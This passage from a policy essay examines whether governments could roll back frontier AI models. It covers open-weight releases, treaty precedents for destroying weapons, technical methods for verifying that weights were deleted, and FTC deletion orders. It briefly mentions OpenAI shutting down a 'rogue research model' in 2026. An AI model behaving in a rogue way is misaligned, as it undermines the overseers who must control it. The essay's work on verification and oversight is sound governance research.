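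The second argument is more convincing. Commenters pointed out that many methods for studying a model's internal workings need only the weights, while far fewer work from code and data. Reinforcement learning strengthens this objection because the code may not reveal what the model learned from its rewards. A project member conceded that the argument about checking was somewhat misleading, since outsiders would not see most of the training data directly.

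Critics also object to the ban on privacy grounds. Under Plan A, governments could monitor almost all large-scale computing, and a model run on one's own machine would be among the few that nobody else could watch. Few people run models this way, but critics compare the option to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it because they could switch to it if needed. Supporters of the ban reply that companies with similar models would compete on privacy.

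The project's members have said that their plan would still work acceptably without the ban, though they expect that terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually if open releases continued. They hope that better defences would by then prevent the worst outcomes.

A ban on new releases would not recall models already in circulation, and even under Plan A's monitoring, enough chips would go unlocated to run them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. For every million chips with 80 GB of memory, the other 1.5% could run nearly 1,900 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

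A government could instead suppress large-scale use and accept that some copies will survive. It would have the models removed from hosting sites, cloud catalogues and company products, without searching private machines. How well this works depends on the harm. Using a model to speed up AI research takes thousands of copies running at once, and inspectors at large data centres would have a good chance of finding them. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy, so suppression would do little more than make the model harder to obtain.

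The last position is to leave open models alone. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they depend on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples, including speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

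A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not affect a model small enough for a phone. But Mozilla's examples also include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained and published in full. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A strict ban on possession would outlaw that version along with DeepSeek-V3.

A recall order could also be challenged on free-speech grounds, at least in the United States. Courts there have treated computer code as a form of speech, but this doesn't make every restriction unlawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, though the program remained easy to find elsewhere. No court has settled how far the same reasoning covers model weights, which people can't read the way they can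 read a program.

American policy has mostly favoured openness. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, recommended monitoring open models while keeping the option to restrict "certain future classes of model weights". By September 2026, according to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

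In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose deciding model by model, with developers publishing weights only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable, because open weights "come with no undo button". They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite terms that forbade it. Their rule is sensible for future releases, though it can't help with models that have already been released. It would fit a compute cap well, because a model below the cap can still be dangerous to publish.

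### Withdrawing closed models while open ones remain

If governments can't recall open models, the value of withdrawing closed ones depends on how much stronger the closed ones are. 凤凰网 reports Hugging Face's estimate that leading open models reach scores similar to those of closed models two to five months later. Mozilla puts the lag at about four months. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, it appeared to be four to seven months.

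Open models are already nearly as capable as closed ones for many purposes. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, according to results relayed by 凤凰网. Amazon measured about 71% for the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though the set-ups may have differed. Withdrawing the closed models would hardly reduce anyone's ability to do software engineering with AI. It would mainly move customers to open models, many of them Chinese, and end the monitoring that a closed model's owner can provide.

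Open models can also catch up quickly in more dangerous fields. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September 2026 finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Withdrawing Mythos Preview today because it can build such tools would therefore achieve very little.

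The case for withdrawal is stronger for a closed model that can do something no open model can, which may be true of GPT-6.2 Astra, given its results on Zero Energy. Before withdrawing a closed model, a regulator should therefore run the same tests for dangerous abilities on it and on the best open models, after removing the open models' safeguards and giving them good supporting software. If the open models did about as well, restricting who may use the closed one would usually make more sense than withdrawing it. A rule based on compute alone could remove GPT-4 from OpenAI's servers while leaving people free to download GLM-5.3, which is far more capable.

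Sparing open models would also give owners of closed models a reason to publish their weights. A company that expected to lose a model in a rollback could release the weights before the cut-off date and keep selling a service based on them. It may prefer losing exclusive control to losing the model. The rollback would then increase the number of models that nobody can recall. To prevent this, governments would have to ban publishing the weights of models trained above the proposed cap as soon as they announced negotiations, well before they decided which closed models to withdraw.

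## How did earlier treaties get rid of existing weapons?

Governments have agreed several times to destroy weapons they had lawfully built. Naval powers scrapped dozens of battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared. A rollback of closed AI models could use procedures from all three treaties, but it would be harder to enforce because a company could keep a whole model by hiding one copy of its weights, whereas a government that hid one missile would keep only that missile.

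### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Each member had 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, where it kept them and which factories had made them. Eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. This meant that no country had to disarm completely before seeing the others start. Members could choose their own method as long as the result was irreversible, but they could not dump weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. The United States burned part of its stock in special incinerators and broke down most of the rest with chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation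 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at each site during destruction and checked the weapons going in against the country's declaration.

The ten-year deadline passed in 2007, and the convention allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia, the United States and Libya all missed the extended deadline. The other members let them continue under detailed plans with extra reporting. Russia finished in September 2017. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. OPCW (2023) confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone.

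Destroying the weapons was slow because they were dangerous to handle and people living near the storage sites objected to incinerators. The American programme cost around $40 billion, or about $1.4 million a tonne. Russia spent over 300 billion roubles ($5 billion to $10 billion, depending on the exchange rate), and other countries helped to pay. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, so a treaty on AI models could set a deadline of weeks. Most of the expense would come from checking that owners had complied.

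As an exception for research, the convention lets a member keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents for medical work and for developing protection such as gas masks and antidotes, much as two laboratories still keep smallpox virus. The limit makes sense because a tonne is enough for a laboratory but far too little for a war. A model has no equivalent of a small quantity, because even one copy gives a safety researcher all of its capabilities. A comparable limit would have to apply to the computing power available for running the model.

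### What Syria did not declare

OPCW inspectors can watch a government destroy the weapons it declares, but they depend on the government to declare all of them. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out in 2014 and destroyed. In 2017 Syrian government forces used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun.

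The inspectors had doubted the declaration from the start. They knew that something was missing but didn't know where it was. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they have raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026.

The inspectors made progress only after Assad fell in December 2024. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government has facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Syrian teams working with the inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, and ingredients for sarin.

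Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites, according to an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes the bombs' category as unfilled munitions and related equipment. Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first missile on 26 November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

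The search continues, and the OPCW has information on more than 100 further sites that may have been involved. At one location, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a team identified more suspected equipment in early November 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts his country will ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

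Assad's government thus hid bombs, rockets and mixing equipment from suspicious inspectors for more than a decade. Model weights would be much easier to hide, because even a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking fits on a drive smaller than a paperback.

A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country at short notice. MIRI's draft copies this power, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years. A similar clause in an AI treaty would deter little cheating if governments were as reluctant to use it.

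### Missiles

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the two governments signed it in December 1987, they exchanged lists of their missiles and launchers, with the locations. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and from then they had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest.

Several kinds of inspection followed:

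- Baseline inspections checked the lists. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains that each side counted the other's missiles 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect.
- Elimination inspections let each side watch the other destroy its missiles.
- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base or factory had stopped its banned work.
- Short-notice inspections allowed a limited number of return visits to declared sites, including closed ones, for 13 years.
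- Inspectors could also watch the gates of one factory in each country for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20.

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), reproduced by the US State Department, gave very specific instructions for destroying each type of missile. Americans had to cut the body of a cruise missile in two lengthwise, sever its wings and tail, and crush its nose. Crews burned the stages of ballistic missiles or blew them up. They also had to cut up the launching equipment and saw at least 78 centimetres off the back of an SS-20 launch vehicle. Each side could put 15 disabled missiles on display.

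The treaty also prevented either side from using the destruction as a weapons test. Crews could not attach measuring instruments to a stage before burning it, and if they destroyed a missile by launching it, they could record only the data needed for safety. A treaty on AI models would need a similar rule for the period before deletion. Otherwise an owner could use that time to collect millions of answers from a model and then train a smaller one on them.

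The treaty let a missile's owner remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance parts before destroying the missile. The United States later rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs. The treaty therefore eliminated a means of delivery but left the explosives. This was still worthwhile, because the missiles and launchers made a quick strike from the ground possible and would take time to replace.

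Deleting an AI model may destroy the part that is easiest to replace. If OpenAI deleted GPT-4 but kept the code, the training data and 100,000 H100s, it could repeat the training computation in about six days. Deletion would delay a return to the old model only if inspectors also monitored the chips.

Both sides met the INF Treaty's deadline. According to a history of the American inspection agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors carried out more than 400 inspections in three years and Soviet inspectors more than 230. Crews blew up the last SS-20 missiles in May 1991.

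The ban on new missiles was less durable. Regular inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and also complained that it did not limit China's missiles. Russia said it would hold off deploying missiles the treaty had banned, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

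Longer monitoring at Votkinsk would probably not have caught the disputed missile, because a different manufacturer made it. Under a compute cap, inspectors would similarly have to look for new models as well as surviving copies of old ones, and to search sites that had never held a banned model.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the large warships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, finished or not. The treaty's tables list the ships to scrap and their ages. The American table, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, starts with 28 ships, of which 15 were 13 to 20 years old and 13 were still under construction.

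Giving up the 15 older ships was a modest loss, since the treaty treated a battleship as due for replacement after 20 years. Giving up the unfinished ships was a much larger loss, because they would have been among the most powerful afloat and the government had already spent heavily on them, though it did save the cost of completing them. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total tonnage sent for scrapping under the treaty at over 1.6 million tons.

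The treaty's full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, owners had to make the ships unable to fight by removing equipment such as guns, ammunition and range-finders. Within 18 months they had to sink the ships, break them up or convert them into targets. The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed them, because nobody can secretly keep a battleship in service for long.

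The hardest argument was over Mutsu, a Japanese battleship. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that Japan, Britain and the United States each keep one ship of the newest generation, and he listed Mutsu for scrapping as an unfinished ship. Japan replied that its navy had commissioned the ship a few weeks earlier. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, adds that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of it, so scrapping it would have been deeply unpopular.

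Japan kept Mutsu, and the United States and Britain wanted something in return. Hughes first suggested that the United States finish two ships of its own. Navy General Board describes how the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, protested that Britain had nothing comparable to finish. In the end, the Americans completed two ships, the British built two new ones, and all three countries gave up older ships in exchange.

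One exception had become five, and the three powers ended up with eight of the newest ships instead of three. Yet the tonnage that the United States could keep rose by only 5%, and Britain's fell slightly. A similar bargain over AI models could look balanced if negotiators counted only the number of models. A country that gave up GPT-4 to keep a model finished last month would have as many models as before, but with a much stronger model in place of GPT-4.

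The treaty also let each country convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, to save money. The United States converted Lexington and Saratoga, both listed in the scrapping table. Japan converted Akagi and Kaga, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Carriers soon mattered more than battleships, though negotiators in 1922 had considered them secondary. An AI treaty that let owners convert banned models to a harmless-looking use, such as producing training data for smaller models, would run the same risk.

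For ships that stayed in service, the treaty set a limit much like MIRI's limit on post-training. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions they could not fit bigger guns or thicker side armour. The 3,000 tons was about 14% of the weight of the smaller American battleships and 7% of the weight of Britain's Hood, so the allowance was proportionally smaller for larger ships, as MIRI's is for larger models. Unlike MIRI's limit, the naval rule also distinguished defensive changes from offensive ones. That distinction still left room for argument, and the American navy used the 3,000 tons to justify making Lexington and Saratoga heavier than the limit for converted carriers.

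The Washington Naval Treaty largely stopped the building of battleships until it expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Navies put some of the money they saved into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

### Are these precedents for MIRI's cap?

Besides the naval treaty, Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START as a precedent for a cap below the current maximum. START limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, so both had to phase out more than 4,000.

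Like the naval treaty, START reduced existing weapons, whereas MIRI's cap would leave existing models alone. START required countries to destroy launchers, such as missile silos and bombers, but let them store the warheads. That makes it a weaker precedent for deletion than it may seem, since the equivalent for a model would be closer to withdrawing it and storing the weights.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a better match for MIRI's approach. Scher and colleagues mention it as an example of a numerical limit. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but did not affect larger weapons that already existed. The United States kept a nine-megaton bomb, 60 times the limit, until 1997. This shows that governments will agree to cap development while leaving larger existing weapons alone, and that those weapons can remain for more than two decades.

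### Would the same methods work on model weights?

Destruction worked best when inspectors could count the weapons and missing a few did little harm. If the Soviet Union had hidden 1% of its INF missiles, it would have kept about 18, and it could not have openly tested them or trained crews. A company that hid one of a hundred copies of a model could remake the other 99 in an afternoon. Inspectors would therefore have to find every copy, a standard no weapons treaty has required them to meet.

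Using a hidden copy on a large scale would still take thousands of chips. Chips, like missiles, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies make the advanced ones.

MIRI's proposed agreement applies the procedures of earlier arms treaties to AI chips. Members would have 120 days to declare their larger clusters, with the chips' serial numbers where available. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. A rollback could use the same system to prevent large-scale use of a deleted model, even if a copy survived.

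The number of owners is less of a problem for closed models. Only eight countries declared chemical weapons, and only two had to destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. The known closed models above 10^25 FLOP also belong to a few companies, though each company may have copies with cloud providers or on employees' machines. Open-weight models have no such limit on owners, because anyone can download and keep a copy.

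Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching a crew saw it in half. Watching a technician shred a drive would prove less, because the same model file may be on another drive. Technical proof of erasure is a separate problem, and it would also have to deal with undeclared copies.

Weapons treaties also benefited from the time it takes to rebuild weapons. A battleship took about three years to build, so the other powers would have had plenty of warning if one country started replacing its ships. But rebuilding is much faster when a treaty permits a similar weapon. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships, and the United States tested a ground-launched version of its Tomahawk naval missile 16 days after withdrawing. Under a compute cap, a developer with a permitted model just below the limit would have most of the code and experience needed to train a banned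 one, so the cap would have to keep the developer from using enough chips to do it.

Finally, governments gave up these weapons because they could do without them. The US government called its chemical stockpile obsolete, according to VOA, and in 1985 Congress ordered most of it destroyed, long before the convention took effect. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many INF missiles as the United States, but in return the United States destroyed missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Both countries kept their long-range missiles, so neither gave up nuclear deterrence.

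Some AI models are obsolete too. OpenAI could probably delete GPT-4 without much commercial loss, but this would do little for safety, since anyone can download a stronger model. Owners of the strongest closed models would lose more by deleting them, because they still depend on them for revenue and research.

The cap determines how evenly a rollback would divide the losses. At 10^26 FLOP, the only known models above the cap are American, so China would have nothing to delete, as far as outsiders can tell. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also cover Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek has published that model's weights and could download them again after deleting its own copies. Chinese companies would therefore lose very little permanently, even as American companies gave up their closed models. American negotiators would probably demand something in return, such as inspections of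 Chinese chips or an end to new open-weight releases.

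## Can anyone verify that a model's weights have been deleted?

Inspectors can confirm that a particular machine no longer holds a model's weights, but they cannot rule out a copy elsewhere, and one copy is enough to restore the whole model. However good verification technology becomes, other governments would have to take an owner's claim of deletion partly on trust.

### Erasing a drive

When someone deletes a file in the ordinary way, the computer usually removes only the record of where the file is. The data stay on the drive until something else overwrites them. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish three more thorough methods. Their July 2025 draft describes them as follows:

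- Clearing overwrites the data with the drive's normal commands, which defeats simple recovery tools.
- Purging uses special commands built into the drive, or a strong magnet on some older types, so that even a well-equipped laboratory cannot recover the data.
- Destroying makes the drive itself unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

Clearing can miss a lot of data, because many drives have spare capacity that users cannot reach. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage that shows the user 900 GB. At that ratio, a storage system advertised as 100 TB would have almost 14 TB of hidden space, enough for six copies of a 2 TB model.

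If a drive has encrypted everything from the start, its owner can purge it in a fraction of a second by destroying the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable. But anyone with a copy of the key can still read the data, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method unless the owner is confident about where every key has been. An inspector could hardly be that confident, because a key is short enough to copy by hand.

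NIST's guide is for organisations that want their own data gone. It lets them judge success largely from the drive's report that an erase command has finished, and it treats sampling the contents afterwards as unnecessary in most cases. The final edition, published in September 2025, also covers how far to trust a manufacturer's implementation of these commands. Under a rollback, inspectors would also have to consider that the owner may want to keep the data.

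Physical destruction avoids most of these problems. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising modern drives unless the data are of low sensitivity, because small fragments can hold so much. That is stricter than a model requires, because somebody who recovers a fiftieth of a model's weights can't run it, whereas even one page of a secret file can reveal something. The working memory of AI chips loses its contents when the power goes off. Inspectors could therefore have the operator switch off the machines and melt the drives, which cost little compared with the chips.

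The owner would first want to move other files off those drives, and could move the weights with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that someone could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output from a cluster.

### How a machine can prove that it is empty

If the owner needs to keep the storage, inspectors can use a proof of secure erasure, which forces the machine to fill itself with something else. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea in 2010 for small devices such as wireless sensors. Their efficient version works like this:

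1. The inspector's computer generates enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and sends them.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever it held before.
3. The last part of the data, at least 128 bits, serves as a key. The device uses it to compute a keyed digest, a short code that depends on the key and on every bit of the other data.
4. The inspector's computer calculates the same digest from its own copy and compares the two.

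Random data can't be compressed, so a device filled with it has no room left for an old file. The key has to be sent last because a device that already had it could compute the digest as the data arrived and discard the data instead of storing it. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, Perito and Tsudik needed about a minute to send the data and at least 28 seconds to compute the digest.

Suppose an inspector wants to check a 100 TB store whose owner has secretly kept a 2 TB model on it. The inspector sends 100 TB of random data, which takes 33 minutes over a 400-gigabit link, and then asks for a 128-bit digest of all of it. Only 98 TB fits alongside the model, so the owner lacks 2 TB of the data needed to compute the digest. The chance of guessing it is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

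Computing a digest of the whole store takes time, so the inspector might instead ask for blocks chosen at random. If a share f of the blocks is missing, the chance that t requests include at least one missing block is

1 − (1 − f)^t

If 2% of the data is missing, an inspector who requests 228 blocks will catch the owner 99% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the owner's chance of escaping detection falls to about one in 600 million. An owner could improve those odds by compressing the model first. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, the model takes up 0.5 TB, and an inspector who requests 1,000 blocks would miss it about 0.7% of the time. Requesting 4,000 blocks would restore roughly the original margin.

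The test works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has. If the store really holds 102 TB, it can pass and still keep the model. Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has altered the hardware, and they say that software alone can't detect such changes. Inspectors would therefore have to open some of the machines and compare the parts with the manufacturer's records.

The device must also have no outside help, or it could pass the random data to a second machine and have that machine answer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues replace complete isolation with a time limit in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The inspector requests one random block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device itself. They proved that this works if communication with the second machine is slow enough.

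### Tests on AI hardware

Engineers have begun to adapt the method to data centres. In *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering company Amodo Design, samdorey describes trials on Nvidia's H200 chips. Filling a whole rack would require about 500 TB of random data, which would take two to three hours to send over a fast link. To avoid sending so much, the engineers followed Bursuc and colleagues in sending a short seed from which the machine computes the data.

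This creates another way to cheat, because a machine could discard some of the data and recompute them when asked. The engineers therefore made recomputation too slow. They assumed a millisecond for an answer. Their processor could perform about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in that time, so they arranged the data to make recreating a missing piece take at least 65,536.

From these trials, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a unit with several of Nvidia's newer chips, would take 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 TB of disks as well could take more than 24 hours. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged about 160 MB a second once its fast cache was full, and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. The engineers hope to write to several drives in parallel, but for a one-off deletion it might be simpler to melt the drives and replace them.

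Three difficulties remain:

- The machine needs some memory for the wiping program and drivers. The engineers expect this to come to less than 1 GiB. But if every tray in a cluster kept 1 GiB, a 2 TB model could in principle survive in pieces across about 1,900 trays.
- Inspectors have to wipe connected machines at the same time, or the owner could move the model from one to the next. Network switches have memory too, and the engineers have yet to work out how to wipe it.
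- A limit of one millisecond would not exclude a machine in the next building, since a signal can travel about 100 km through optical fibre and back in that time. Inspectors would need a tighter limit, or they would have to disconnect the cables.

None of these problems looks impossible to solve. With good access and a day or two at each site, inspectors could probably establish that the machines they examined held no copy of the weights.

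### Why no test can rule out another copy

Testing a company's machines cannot show that it has deleted every copy of a model. The company could keep one copy on a drive in a safe and never connect the drive to anything. Every machine the inspectors tested would then give the same answers as if that copy had been destroyed too, so any test that cleared an honest company would also clear this one.

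No improvement in cryptography could prove that somebody has deleted an ordinary file. Cryptography can prove that somebody has certain data, because they can compute something that would be impossible without it. But it can't prove that they lack the data, because a person who has it can do everything that a person without it can. Physicists have designed schemes that prove the deletion of information held in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly, but these don't work for model weights, which are ordinary numbers that can be copied exactly.

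*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims", such as the claim that no copy of a model remains, among the main challenges of checking AI agreements. Designs for monitoring computation have the same limit. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what data centres do, leaves secret data centres out of its scope and suggests that the solutions to that problem are more political than technical. A copy of a model's weights on a drive in a safe is much harder to find than a data centre.

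Better monitoring can stop new copies of the weights from leaving a cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record a hash of everything that passed, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check them against the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues also describe a gateway that would block subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

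However, a tap cannot detect copies made before it was installed. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a 2 TB model takes less than half an hour to copy. Taps installed after a model had been in service for a year could not show where all the copies went. Taps would help most if governments had them installed when negotiations opened, before owners knew which models they would lose.

### Evidence about hidden copies

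Inspectors would have to look for signs of a hidden copy, starting from the owner's declaration of what copies exist. The declaration should cover the original weights, fine-tuned and compressed versions, and the partly trained copies that developers save during a training run. Even an honest owner would find it difficult to list them all. A company that serves a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, with eight chips per copy, has 12,500 copies in chip memory alone. When OpenAI shut down its rogue research model and related models in July 2026, it at first overlooked one version.

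Access logs and backup records can show where a declaration is incomplete. If the backup system copied a file to a second site every night, inspectors would expect the declaration to list that site. But the owner keeps most of these records and can edit them. Records held by a separate company, such as a cloud provider or a firm that stores backup tapes, are better evidence because the owner would need that company's help to falsify them. No log would cover a copy that a spy had stolen without the owner's knowledge.

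Inspectors could also interview the engineers who ran the storage systems and compare their accounts. This works best when a deception involves many people. Training a large model takes hundreds of employees, but hiding one drive takes only one or two, so there may be no potential whistleblower to protect.

Inspectors' last chance to find a hidden copy is when somebody uses it. Before deletion, they could record the model's answers to a secret set of questions, then later ask the same questions of services suspected of running a copy. Close matches would justify an investigation, though a model distilled from the old one might give similar answers. The method would fail if the owner used the copy only internally.

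Large-scale internal use would still need many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, and eight of these chips would be enough to run a hidden trillion-parameter model.

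Each search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors initially put the chance of a hidden copy at 20%, and that a search would find it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. Five independent searches like this would bring it below 1%. Real searches are less independent because most start from the same list of sites declared by the owner, so leaving one site off can defeat several searches at once. Inspectors should therefore give more credence to a single source that the owner doesn't control than to another review of the owner's files.

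### What happened when regulators ordered deletion

Most experience with ordered deletion comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has made companies destroy models built on data they obtained or used unlawfully. According to EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, the reasoning is that a business should not keep profiting from such models.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook profiles. According to Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms or equations that came even partly from those data. The case also gives reason to be wary of deletion certificates. Years earlier, Facebook had asked for and received confirmation that the data were gone. In March 2018, as a former Cambridge Analytica employee was taking the story to the press, Facebook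 said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

In January 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to destroy the models it had developed with users' photos. The company had to confirm the destruction in a written statement under penalty of perjury. Yet one of the FTC's allegations was that Everalbum had told users it would erase their content when they closed their accounts, then kept it indefinitely, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. The company neither admitted nor denied this.

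A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition on its customers, followed in December 2023. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the company had to delete the images and any models derived from them. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's chief executive must certify compliance with the order every year. The company must also have outsiders assess its information security, but those assessments check how it protects data, not whether it still has old models.

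The evidence in these cases was mostly the companies' own statements. That may be enough for a pharmacy chain, which has little reason to risk a perjury case over an old facial recognition system. The owner of a frontier model would have a much stronger motive to cheat, and so would a government that wanted to use the model itself.

The most recent case was voluntary. Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had held the photos for twelve years by then, so copies had a long time to spread.

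The FTC may now be moving away from ordering deletion. Its settlement with OkCupid did not require anyone to delete data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, and a commissioner said the same day that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts that model deletion can deter wrongdoing but argues that it can be far out of proportion to the offence, because a company may lose a whole model over a small amount of tainted data. This objection matters less under a compute cap, where the whole model exceeds the limit. But the FTC's orders are also a weaker precedent for a rollback, because they punish misconduct and a rollback would apply to models that companies trained lawfully.

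A rollback law would also have to deal with court orders to preserve evidence. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them. A court could make a similar order about a model's weights, and the owner could not then obey both the court and the treaty.

### What an owner keeps after deleting the weights

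After deleting the weights, the owner still has the code, the training data and engineers who know which methods worked. It may also have smaller models distilled from the deleted one, and text that the deleted model generated. A trillion tokens of that text would fit in about 4 TB and could be used to train a successor.

Partly trained copies would be the most valuable files left after a deletion. If xAI deleted Grok 4 but kept a copy saved nine-tenths of the way through training, it would have to repeat only the last tenth to recreate the model.

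Retraining a deleted model from scratch with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute used to train Grok 4, would take about 146 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $880 million. A drive that could hold a hidden copy of the weights costs a few hundred dollars, so a developer would have a considerable incentive to keep one.

Retraining also gets quicker as methods improve. The table assumes that the compute needed to match Grok 4 falls by a factor of three each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite. The last column is for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

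| Start of retraining | Compute needed (FLOP) | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
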